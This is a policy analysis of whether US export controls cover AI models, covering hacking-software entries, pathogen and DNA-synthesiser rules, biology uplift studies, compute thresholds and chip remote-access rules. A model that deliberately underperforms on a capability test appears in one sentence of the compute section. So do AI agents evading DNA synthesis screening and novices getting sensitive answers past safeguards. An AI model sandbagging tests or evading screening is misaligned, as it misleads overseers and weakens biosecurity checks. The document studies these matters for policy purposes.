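The entries clearly cover an agent sold with an attack framework, may well cover a model trained to write exploits, and probably don't cover a general model that happens to be good at writing them. The difference comes mostly from the words "specially designed".

#### A general model that can write exploits

A model that writes a working exploit has generated intrusion software in any ordinary sense. But under the EAR's definition, an item is specially designed only if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function in the entry, or if it is software for use in or with listed hardware. BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* explains that the second test usually decides the matter for software, but that test is little help with a model that works on its own.

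BIS illustrates the first branch with a garage door opener. The opener sends a coded signal that could in principle set off an explosive, but it isn't specially designed as a detonator, because its range is short and its encoding is basic. The comparison only partly fits a frontier model. The model's programming skill also has ordinary uses, such as writing accounting software, but the best models are very good at exploiting software, whereas the opener would make a poor detonator. A government lawyer could argue that a developer who trained a model on thousands of exploit-writing exercises gave it the properties that 4D004 describes.

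The developer would have a good answer, because the definition releases general-purpose software if documents from its development, such as design papers and marketing plans, show that its makers had no particular use in mind. BIS wrote this release for software used "in or with" other products, so it fits a stand-alone model imperfectly. Even so, it would be hard to classify a product that millions of people use for tasks such as email and homework as software for generating exploits.

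Even if entry 4D004 did cover the model, it would affect few customers. BIS's FAQs state that running penetration-testing software from an American server is not an export and that the EAR do not control services. BIS was answering a consultant who ran the tool himself for foreign clients. An API customer directs the model from abroad, but the software still stays in the United States. Open weights would normally be excluded as published material. The entry would matter mainly when a developer sent private weights to a foreign office or partner.

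4E001.c could matter more for API access because a model's answers leave the server. If a user in Brazil asks how to defeat a particular sandbox and the model works out an unpublished method, the explanation might be technology for developing intrusion software. This would give a specific legal basis to Rozenshtein's theory that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. But ACE would usually allow the answer to go to a private user in Brazil, and the disclosure carve-out would apply if the user worked for the sandbox's maker and wanted to fix the sandbox, though the provider could rarely tell which kind of user it had.

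#### A model trained for security research

The words "or modified" matter more for a specialised model. A company that further trains a general model to write exploits has arguably modified software for the generation of intrusion software. The general-purpose release is part of the definition of "specially designed", so it may not apply to a model that is later modified.

A developer's good intentions wouldn't change the classification. BIS considers much penetration-testing software to be specially designed to deliver and control intrusion software, even though defenders buy it. A model trained only to find flaws and write patches would be less likely to be controlled, because finding a vulnerability is different from generating an exploit. A version with looser refusals, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, is harder to classify if its developer changed only the refusals and didn't teach the model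 anything new.

The disclosure and response exclusions are narrower than their names suggest. They let an American researcher explain an exploit to a Chinese software company that needs to fix the flaw. But BIS says a seller can't use them to supply a tool to every private customer in a country like China just because the customer wants better security. Sending the weights of a research model to that software company for general use would therefore probably require a licence, while ACE would usually allow sending them to a German security firm without one.

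#### An agent sold with an attack framework

An attack framework, which is software that delivers exploits and then controls the compromised machines, is close to a textbook case of 4D004. BIS gives the example of a commercial tool specially designed to deliver exploits to a phone. Such a tool would still fall under the entry if someone added an agent to choose targets and operate it. The agent's own code would probably fall under the entry too if the company wrote it to run attacks. A general model that the agent calls over an API would not become a hacking tool merely because someone connected it to one.

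A framework can fall outside 4D004 in two ways. If anyone may download it, it is outside the EAR altogether. If it encrypts its traffic, as many do, it usually stays under the older encryption entries, which have their own licence exception. Soliman and colleagues explain that BIS closed a potential loophole in that exception in May 2022 by adding the same ban on unauthorised use that ACE already had.

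### Why the June letter did not use these entries

When Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it cited its powers over emerging technologies and military-intelligence users, not the intrusion-software entries. It has not publicly explained why it left those entries out.

The controls on hacking software would have been a poor basis for the ban Commerce wanted on nearly every foreigner. Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic specially designed a public chatbot to generate intrusion software, and then explain why its own FAQs on remote use no longer applied. Even if it had won both arguments, License Exception ACE would have allowed access for private customers in most countries. ACE also allows most deemed exports to private individuals, so a Chinese engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco could normally have kept working.

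Most legal commentary on the letter has focused on other questions. Harvard Law Review thought it unlikely that Commerce could have classified the models under a control list entry, but discussed only the abandoned entry for model weights. Just Security wrote that the models had not previously been under any export controls, which is hard to reconcile with 4D004 covering them all along. Rozenshtein did not say which entry his theory about a model's answers would rest on.

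Exporters have to classify products by the words of each entry, not by the general purpose of export controls. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the argument that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability that export controls exist to govern. That may well be right about their purpose, but it doesn't show that a model fits the words of an entry. Reading "generation" broadly enough to include any model that can write malicious code would cover far too many models, since all large language models can support malicious cyber operations in some form, according to the security company Recorded Future.

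### A new entry based on measured capability

If the wording of existing controls doesn't cover AI models, BIS could write new controls based on what a model can do. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes a definition of AI weaponisation that includes any system with an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm. A model that can generate zero-day exploits would qualify, whatever its developer intended. The paper also calls for regularly updated tests to support the thresholds in export rules.

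This would solve the problem of general-purpose releases, since a developer could no longer avoid the control by showing that it had built the model for everyone. But it would also bring back much of the trouble of 2015, since defenders need zero-day capability to test their own systems, and a low threshold would deny it to a hospital in Spain as well as to a spy.

A control-list entry for model weights would bind a few large developers, whereas the 2015 proposal threatened thousands of researchers who exchanged exploits and had no export lawyers. Researchers could still report a flaw to the software's maker without a licence. The entry would burden them through lost access to models, which an exception like ACE could reduce.

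Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could start with the 0Y521 series, a temporary place on the control list for new technologies. Its codes include 0D521 for software and 0E521 for technology. According to Akin Gump, BIS can use the series for items "not listed elsewhere" if the Departments of Defense and State agree that the items offer a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if foreign policy reasons justify control. Putting a frontier model in the series would therefore mean accepting that 4D004 doesn't already cover it.

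A listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it by a year, up to twice, if the United States has proposed the control to a group such as Wassenaar (BIS, 2021). If Wassenaar doesn't adopt the control, the item falls back into EAR99 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2020). Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so a permanent listing for American AI models would be difficult to obtain.

BIS first used the 0Y521 series for AI in January 2020, when it listed software for training a neural network to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. It extended the control twice, to the three-year maximum, according to *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). That entry defined a narrow tool by four features, which an exporter could check by looking at the product. An entry based on a model's capability would instead need a published test, but the government's main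 cyber benchmark is classified.

Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies* warns that the series makes it easier for BIS to "control first, ponder later". The criticism is fair, but the June letter had the same fault and applied to only one company. With a public entry, every developer would at least know what was controlled. BIS should ask security researchers about the wording before it publishes, and include the exceptions for defenders in the first version. The entry would then be a sensible control on transferring private weights, though not on API access or published weights.

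## Controls on pathogens and whether a model falls under them

Governments have controlled exports of dangerous pathogens for much longer than exports of hacking software. The rules cover listed organisms, the genetic material and know-how for making them, and some laboratory equipment. Governments did not write these rules for AI models, and most models fall outside them. But one US control, on software that runs DNA synthesisers, depends partly on what the software can do, so it is a useful precedent for a rule about models.

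### What the biological entries cover

The lists come from the Australia Group, a forum that coordinates export controls on items useful for chemical and biological weapons. In 2021 it had 42 participating countries plus the European Union. Two of the group's five lists cover chemicals and chemical manufacturing facilities, and the other three cover biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) includes livestock diseases, such as foot-and-mouth, as well as viruses that kill people.

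Members can change a list through a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a set date. Russia and China are not members, so the group can adopt a control that Russia would block at Wassenaar.

The United States puts these lists into the EAR. Entry 1C351 covers human and animal pathogens and toxins, which BIS (2015) combined in one entry after the Australia Group merged two of its lists. Entry 1C353 covers genetic elements and genetically modified organisms connected with listed agents. Entry 1E001 covers technology "required" for developing or producing them, and the EAR defines "required" as peculiarly responsible for that purpose. Instructions specific to producing a listed virus could meet that test, but advice on keeping cells alive ordinarily would not, because biologists use it for almost everything.

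#### Software for DNA synthesisers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 2D352 in October 2021. It covers software that is designed for controlled DNA synthesisers and assemblers and is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". BIS worried that someone with such software could make a pathogen without obtaining a controlled sample.

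The first half of the test is about purpose and the second is about capability. One commenter objected that an exporter might not know its product could do something it was never meant to do. BIS replied that a control limited to software specially designed for generating pathogens would have been "far too narrow". BIS has therefore already rejected the objection that an AI developer would make to a capability threshold.

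Another commenter argued that ECRA's emerging-technology provision covers only technology in the narrow sense. BIS answered that "technologies" in that provision includes software and commodities. Under that reading, the government could use the provision even if a model's weights are software, which weakens one objection to the June letter on Claude but does not address the lack of a public comment period.

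BIS proposed the 2D352 control for public comment in November 2020 and published the final rule eleven months later, after the Australia Group had adopted the same control. Exports to the group's members generally need no licence, and BIS expected only about 15 additional licence applications.

#### Weapons end uses

Two other rules depend on the purpose of an export. The first, BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that someone will use it to design, produce or stockpile biological weapons anywhere in the world. No licence exception applies, and BIS denies the licence if the export would contribute materially to such weapons.

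The second rule, § 744.6, covers Americans' support for weapons work, whether or not they export anything, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 744.1 General provisions* explains. BIS warned cloud providers in 2009 that a service could need a licence if it provided this kind of support.

### A general model that answers laboratory questions

If a customer abroad asks a general model for help with laboratory work, most of its answers would fall outside the controls, because they explain routine techniques or repeat textbooks and journals. The exclusion for published information removes that material from the EAR altogether.

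A separate exclusion, in § 734.8, covers technology and software arising from fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, provided they have accepted no commercial or national-security restrictions on publication. A university team that meets these conditions could share unpublished results with a foreign colleague, even if a model had helped to produce them. The AI company is less likely to qualify, because a private answer to a paying customer is not usually research that anyone plans to publish.

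An answer could still be controlled technology under 1E001 if it contained unpublished information peculiarly responsible for producing a listed pathogen. An answer is harder to classify if it combines facts from twenty published papers, none of which gives the whole method. The facts are public, but the combination may be exactly what a novice lacks. If the model had only summarised the papers, the developer would have the better argument that the answer is not controlled. The government would have the better argument if the model had solved a problem that the papers left open. A provider handling millions of requests could rarely tell whether the model had summarised the papers or gone beyond them.

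The weights fit these entries poorly. A model that also performs many unrelated tasks is not peculiarly responsible for producing a pathogen, and 2D352 covers only software designed for synthesisers.

The end-use rules fit API access better. If a customer were plainly working on a weapon, § 744.6 could apply to the service even if every answer came from published sources. But the provider has to know the customer's purpose, and it usually won't. Its classifiers might give it that knowledge. A company that kept answering after repeated alerts about apparent weapons work would be taking a serious legal risk, and switching the classifiers off would not be a safe way to avoid that risk.

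BIS can also send is-informed letters under § 744.4. In June it could have cited Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 without safeguards could help sophisticated attackers in biology. But this power covers a specific export, or specified items going to a certain end user. A ban on every foreigner would have fit it no better than it fit the military-intelligence rule.

### A specialised biological design model

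Developers train biological design models mainly on DNA, RNA or protein sequences. The models propose new sequences or predict what a sequence will do, and drug researchers are among their main users.

A model that only writes a sequence to a file does not fall under 2D352, because nobody designed it for a synthesiser. If a manufacturer built the same model into its machine's control software, the combined product would probably meet both parts of the test. Agents are harder to classify. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* finds that general agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work by themselves. An agent that a company wrote to operate a controlled synthesiser might well fall under the entry. The general model behind it would not, for the same reason that connecting a model to an attack framework does not make the model a hacking tool.

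Private weights could fall under a related entry, 2E001, which covers technology for developing 2D352 software. Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software* suggests that this technology could include proprietary algorithms or design specifications. A company that sent an unpublished design model to a foreign synthesiser maker to build into its product might therefore be exporting controlled technology. It would generally not need a licence if the maker were in an Australia Group country such as Germany.

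Entry 1C353 seems to cover physical genetic material, so a sequence that a model outputs as a computer file would count, if at all, as technology for producing that material. Sequences of known pathogens are mostly in public databases and so outside the EAR. A new sequence would not be public, but it might not match anything listed either, since the lists largely name organisms. Novel weapons, which worry developers most, would therefore fall mainly under the end-use rules.

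In practice, export law covers few of these models, because many of the best-known ones come from academic groups that publish the weights. The fundamental research exclusion applies while the makers prepare to publish a model, and the published exclusion applies afterwards. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, published the weights of its genome model Evo 2 in 2025. As a precaution, the institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, though no export rule required this. Anyone with the weights is free to train the model further.

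### How developers define a biological threshold

Export control lists name organisms and equipment, while the leading AI companies base their biological risk thresholds on whom a model could help and how much.

The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests, uses two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of either kind. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

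OpenAI's April 2025 framework makes a similar distinction between High and Critical. High means that a model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Critical means that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention. The test in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is whether a model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional severe harm.

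OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, so it can give a model a high rating even if an equally helpful one is now free to download. The same is true of its cyber thresholds. Such a rating is a reasonable basis for choosing safeguards for one's own product, but a weaker basis for stopping an export.

Several current models have reached the lower level, but the companies have placed none of the models described here at the higher one. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the system card. In September it also put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, with some uncertainty. ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology, in July 2025. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be below Critical.

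Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, explains that the model could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". The company accepted that the block would frustrate doctors and students, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, and biology questions triggered the classifier about 85% less often in tests. Fable 5 could then explain lab results and help clinicians, but Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

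When the classifier blocks a question, Opus 5 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable in biology, but both models are at CB-1. The threshold for public use therefore lies somewhere between CB-1 and CB-2, and it has no name or published score. A government that set its export threshold at CB-1 would restrict Opus 5, the model Anthropic offers as the safer alternative. A CB-2 threshold would not cover any model Anthropic had assessed by September.

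Biologists may get more access through vetting. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme, developed with the US government, that lets life-science professionals use Mythos-class models, and reports that the first participants have enrolled. As with Mythos 5 in June, the government helps decide who gets access, but this time no export order is involved.

### What the uplift studies found

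In early 2025, AI models began to beat experts on biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation group METR (2026). Researchers then ran two fairly large studies of whether such models help people with little training, and got very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 worked under only one of these conditions, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert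 score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory. The novices spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models with safety classifiers turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

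Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. AI users also got further through the steps of most tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical one by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, meaning AI reduced success, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

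The two studies are compatible, because answering a question about a procedure is different from carrying it out. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, which a novice may not notice. But their trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. They had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI users had only four hours of training with the models, and 40% of them never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

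Other laboratory trials have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025, with eight and ten participants. The first found no evidence of uplift, and the second tended to favour AI but was too small to be conclusive.

The newer *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a different comparison. Before launching its Beam model, the AI company Reflection tested whether it gave novices more help in planning a biological attack than Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can already download. Evaluators scored the plans on 14 criteria that outside experts had helped choose. The study involved no laboratory work and its results were not statistically significant, so it isn't conclusive. But comparing a new model with one that is already available is the right approach for a decision about release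 or export.

None of these studies followed a person from an idea to a working weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and tested the steps separately. An attacker would also need to obtain materials unnoticed, produce enough of the agent and spread it, so a large gain on one step may add much less to the overall danger. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift.

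The studies also tested novices, while export controls largely target states. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people with university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned "well-resourced threat actors", so a trial of undergraduates can neither confirm nor refute it.

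### No biological benchmark in the federal review

Officials have not announced a biological test or threshold for the federal review that Trump set up in June. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the August framework as a test of hacking capabilities. The lack of a biological test is strange because Anthropic was already blocking almost every biology question put to Fable 5 when Commerce restricted the model over hacking.

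Biosecurity has been part of CAISI's remit since June 2025, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving biosecurity work it had earlier cut. But Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. A biological benchmark in the federal review could serve as such a trigger if officials also decided what to do when a model exceeded it.

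Governments elsewhere have mostly left the threshold to developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess the risk of biological weapons, but each company defines its own risk levels.

The United States once had a separate reporting threshold for biological models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the threshold for general models. The lower threshold made sense because specialised models need far less computing power. The requirement was not an export control, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

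Two US measures also affect access to training data, though neither controls the models themselves. In January 2025 BIS added certain advanced laboratory instruments to the control list, partly because they produce data suitable for training biological design tools. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts bulk transfers of Americans' genomic data to China and a few other countries. Its main purpose is to stop foreign governments from exploiting the data, and it doesn't cover pathogen sequences.

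### Export law or DNA screening

The main alternative is to control the physical steps. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers, and laboratory rules limit who may hold dangerous pathogens. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats these measures as one part of prevention, alongside separate work on general models, biological data and design tools.

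Screening DNA orders has a big advantage over export law because it works whichever model the attacker used and wherever the attacker lives. An American planning an attack at home with an American model exports nothing, and someone using downloaded weights has no provider to refuse the request, but both may still have to buy DNA. The laboratory trial also supports putting effort into screening, since most novices failed at the practical work even with a model's advice.

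However, screening can miss some buyers, and others can evade it. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy from companies that screen, but this rule would not bind a private buyer. A commenter on the 2D352 rule warned that people could hack benchtop synthesisers to bypass built-in screening. AI may also make evasion easier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites tests in which AI agents evaded synthesis screening better than the median expert.

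Export law is more useful against a foreign state, which can make its own DNA and ignore another country's laboratory rules. BIS could use its existing end-use rules to stop a company from sending private weights to a suspected weapons programme, without a new definition of a dangerous model. But broad controls would do more harm in biology than in most fields, because defensive research uses the same knowledge as weapons work. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

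To limit the risk from novices, screening and laboratory rules should come first, because they work even when a novice uses a model that no export rule can reach. A narrow export entry would still be useful for the private weights of models that could replace scarce weapons experts. BIS could model the entry on 2D352, with a capability test, a public comment period and generally no licence requirement for exports to Australia Group members. BIS would first need a published way to measure the capability, and neither the uplift studies nor Anthropic's two levels yet provide one.

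## The AI Diffusion Rule and its compute threshold

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created entry 4E091, the first US export control on model weights. BIS avoided the problem of measuring a model's capability by counting computing power. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) called the entry the first US export control on AI models, which is right except for a narrow tool for satellite images that BIS listed in 2020.

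The government was concerned mainly with what AI models could do, rather than with compute itself. In the rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS cited intelligence assessments that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

### What 4E091 covered

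The entry applied to closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, the same threshold that Biden's Executive Order 14110 had set for reporting. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, explains that the entry controlled every value a model learns in training, and that the operation count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting the data.

BIS regarded training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry covered no existing model. But if frontier training compute doubles about every six months, the largest models would have reached the threshold by mid-2025 and exceeded it about sixfold by November 2026.

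Open weights were exempt. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule would not "in any way inhibit" their publication. A company could also build a closed model on top of an open one without the new model being controlled, as long as the added training used no more than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of the new model's total, whichever was higher. For example, if the open model had taken 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company could have added 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, because a quarter of the new total is 3.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Adding 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> would have brought the new model under control.

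BIS also exempted closed models "less powerful" than the most advanced open-weight models, even above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). This exemption is close to what Hoefer calls a test of incremental risk.

But BIS wrote the exemption itself in terms of compute. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) exempts a model trained with fewer operations than "the number needed" to train one as capable as the best published model, judged by widely used benchmarks. This test gives a different result from the press release when an open model is unusually efficient. Suppose the best published model took only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and a company has a worse closed model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The closed model is exempt under the press release's description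 but probably not under the text, because it took more operations than were needed to match the published model. Companies could ask BIS to confirm a classification, which might have settled some of these cases.

BIS mainly wanted to keep the best closed models from China, and no export rule could have done much about weights that were already public. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore overstates the problem when it argues that the exemptions made the control "largely symbolic".

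### Who could receive the weights

BIS required a licence to send 4E091 weights anywhere in the world, but relaxed this for companies from the United States and 18 favoured destinations, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Perkins Coie calls this group Tier 1. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and Tier 2 was everywhere else. Tier 2 countries could import limited quantities of chips. For weights, however, an Indian or Polish company was hardly better off than a Chinese one, because BIS would normally refuse a licence to any company headquartered outside Tier 1.

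The only exception for weights, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), depended more on where a company was headquartered than on where it stored them. An American company could store its weights in its own data centre in Brazil without a licence, but the exception did not let it transfer them to a Brazilian company. No company could use the exception to store weights in a Tier 3 country.

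AIA came with strict security conditions. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used, in server rooms without windows. Operators had to vet staff and limit how fast data could leave through any interface to the weights. If that limit still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be narrow, such as an API for sending prompts. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second, a rate that a popular chatbot's ordinary answers easily exceed.

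In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS exempted deemed exports to permanent employees of Tier 1 companies, so a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could have kept working with the weights. Lutnick made no such exemption in his June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The letter also restricted API access to models, which BIS had not prohibited in the rule.

The rule also covered some foreign models. If a French company had trained a model on advanced chips subject to US controls, the weights would have fallen under the EAR even if the training had taken place in France with French staff. BIS treated the data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. The company could have shared the weights with a German partner that met the security conditions, but it would have needed a US licence to share them with an Indian partner.

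### A model just under the threshold

The usual estimate is six operations per weight for each token. Two are the multiplication and addition the model performs with each weight to process the token. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and the estimate includes only these active weights, also called active parameters.

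A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens comes out just under the threshold:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Reaches 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.008 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
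| 800 billion | 20 trillion | 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |

With 5% more data, the model crosses the threshold and its developer may need a licence. The extra data would make hardly any difference to what the model can do. Researchers have found that a language model's error falls roughly as a small power of the amount of training data. With a typical exponent of 0.3, 5% more data removes only about 1.5% of the error that more data could remove. Tests of hacking or biology would probably not show a difference between the two models. The model with 800 billion active parameters has the same training compute as the first model, but it is quite a different product, slower and more expensive to run.

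The estimate is also too rough to decide such a close case. It leaves out some of the computation, including part of what is used to compare tokens with one another, and a developer has to add the operations used in fine-tuning separately. Later training that used 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would put the first model over the threshold.

Any fixed limit, such as a speed limit, produces cases like these, so they aren't a good reason to reject the threshold. A more important problem is that a model's capability can differ by far more than 5% from the level expected for its compute.

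### What compute measures and what it misses

Regulators can apply a training-compute threshold before a model exists, and they can check a developer's figure against the chips it owns or rents. Gupta and Reddie strongly criticise compute thresholds but accept that they suit existing export controls, which agencies run through numerical limits, shipment licences and audits. A model can also deliberately do badly on a capability test, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI told it to, but it can't reduce the compute used to train it.

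The threshold's biggest weakness is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model. If a new method halves it, a developer can produce the equivalent of the 42-trillion-token model with about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well below the threshold. Gupta and Reddie point to Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, two strong models that Chinese companies trained on chips that complied with US export controls.

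BIS sensibly counted later training, but it gave every operation the same weight. A short period of reinforcement learning on hacking exercises could improve a model's hacking ability more than training on web pages with the same amount of compute.

The threshold did not count computing power that a model uses after training. Astra attacked a browser with a team of subordinate agents and more than a day to work. With one agent and ten minutes, the same model would have been much less dangerous, but its training compute would have been identical.

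Specialised models can be dangerous even when their training compute is a tiny fraction of the threshold. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of weights, on small computers about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. They also describe a Chinese dataset for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. These examples are evidence against any policy that treats compute as the measure of military danger. They are a weaker objection to 4E091 itself, because a competent engineer can train such a small model almost anywhere, so requiring a licence would achieve little.

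Compute may be a reasonable first screen, but it is a poor basis for refusing a licence without any test, as BIS would have done for most of the world. China's draft export list of October 2026 uses the same figure of 10<sup>26</sup>.

### How the rule ended

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffery Kessler told officials not to enforce it.

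Gupta and Reddie partly blame the compute threshold for the decision to drop the rule. They argue that because the government had never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, officials could do so without discussing weapons. A clearer purpose might have made the decision harder to defend. But the complaint about second-tier countries would have applied equally to a capability threshold with the same country groups.

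Entry 4E091 stayed in the EAR for another 18 months. It was still there when Lutnick restricted the Claude models in June 2026, but it would have been little use to him because of how it treated API access and permanent employees. BIS removed it in the rule on remote access to chips that took effect on November 19, 2026. In that rule, BIS said it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a few provisions on chips, including an exception for chip manufacturing.

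### Controlling chips instead of models

The November rule restricts remote access to the machines that train and run models. Before it, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS's opinions on cloud services allowed this. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it.

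The licence requirement for data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Based on Perkins Coie's conversions for the Diffusion Rule, 12 million TPP is about 760 high-end chips from early 2025.

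Running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit could not train a frontier model there in any useful time, but it could still fine-tune an open model or run one for many users.

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS counts data centres together if they share work as a single system. A company could therefore rent chips below the limit at each of several unconnected sites. This would help it run finished models more than train new ones, because training usually needs chips that communicate constantly.

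Data centres that already supply such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, and will consider licence applications case by case. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The remote-access control applies to exported chips, so on its face it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips that have never left the United States.

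Chips are easier to control than model weights because they are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, need a lot of electricity, and can't be copied. A data centre can also stop renting out its chips at any time, whereas no licence condition can bring back stolen weights.

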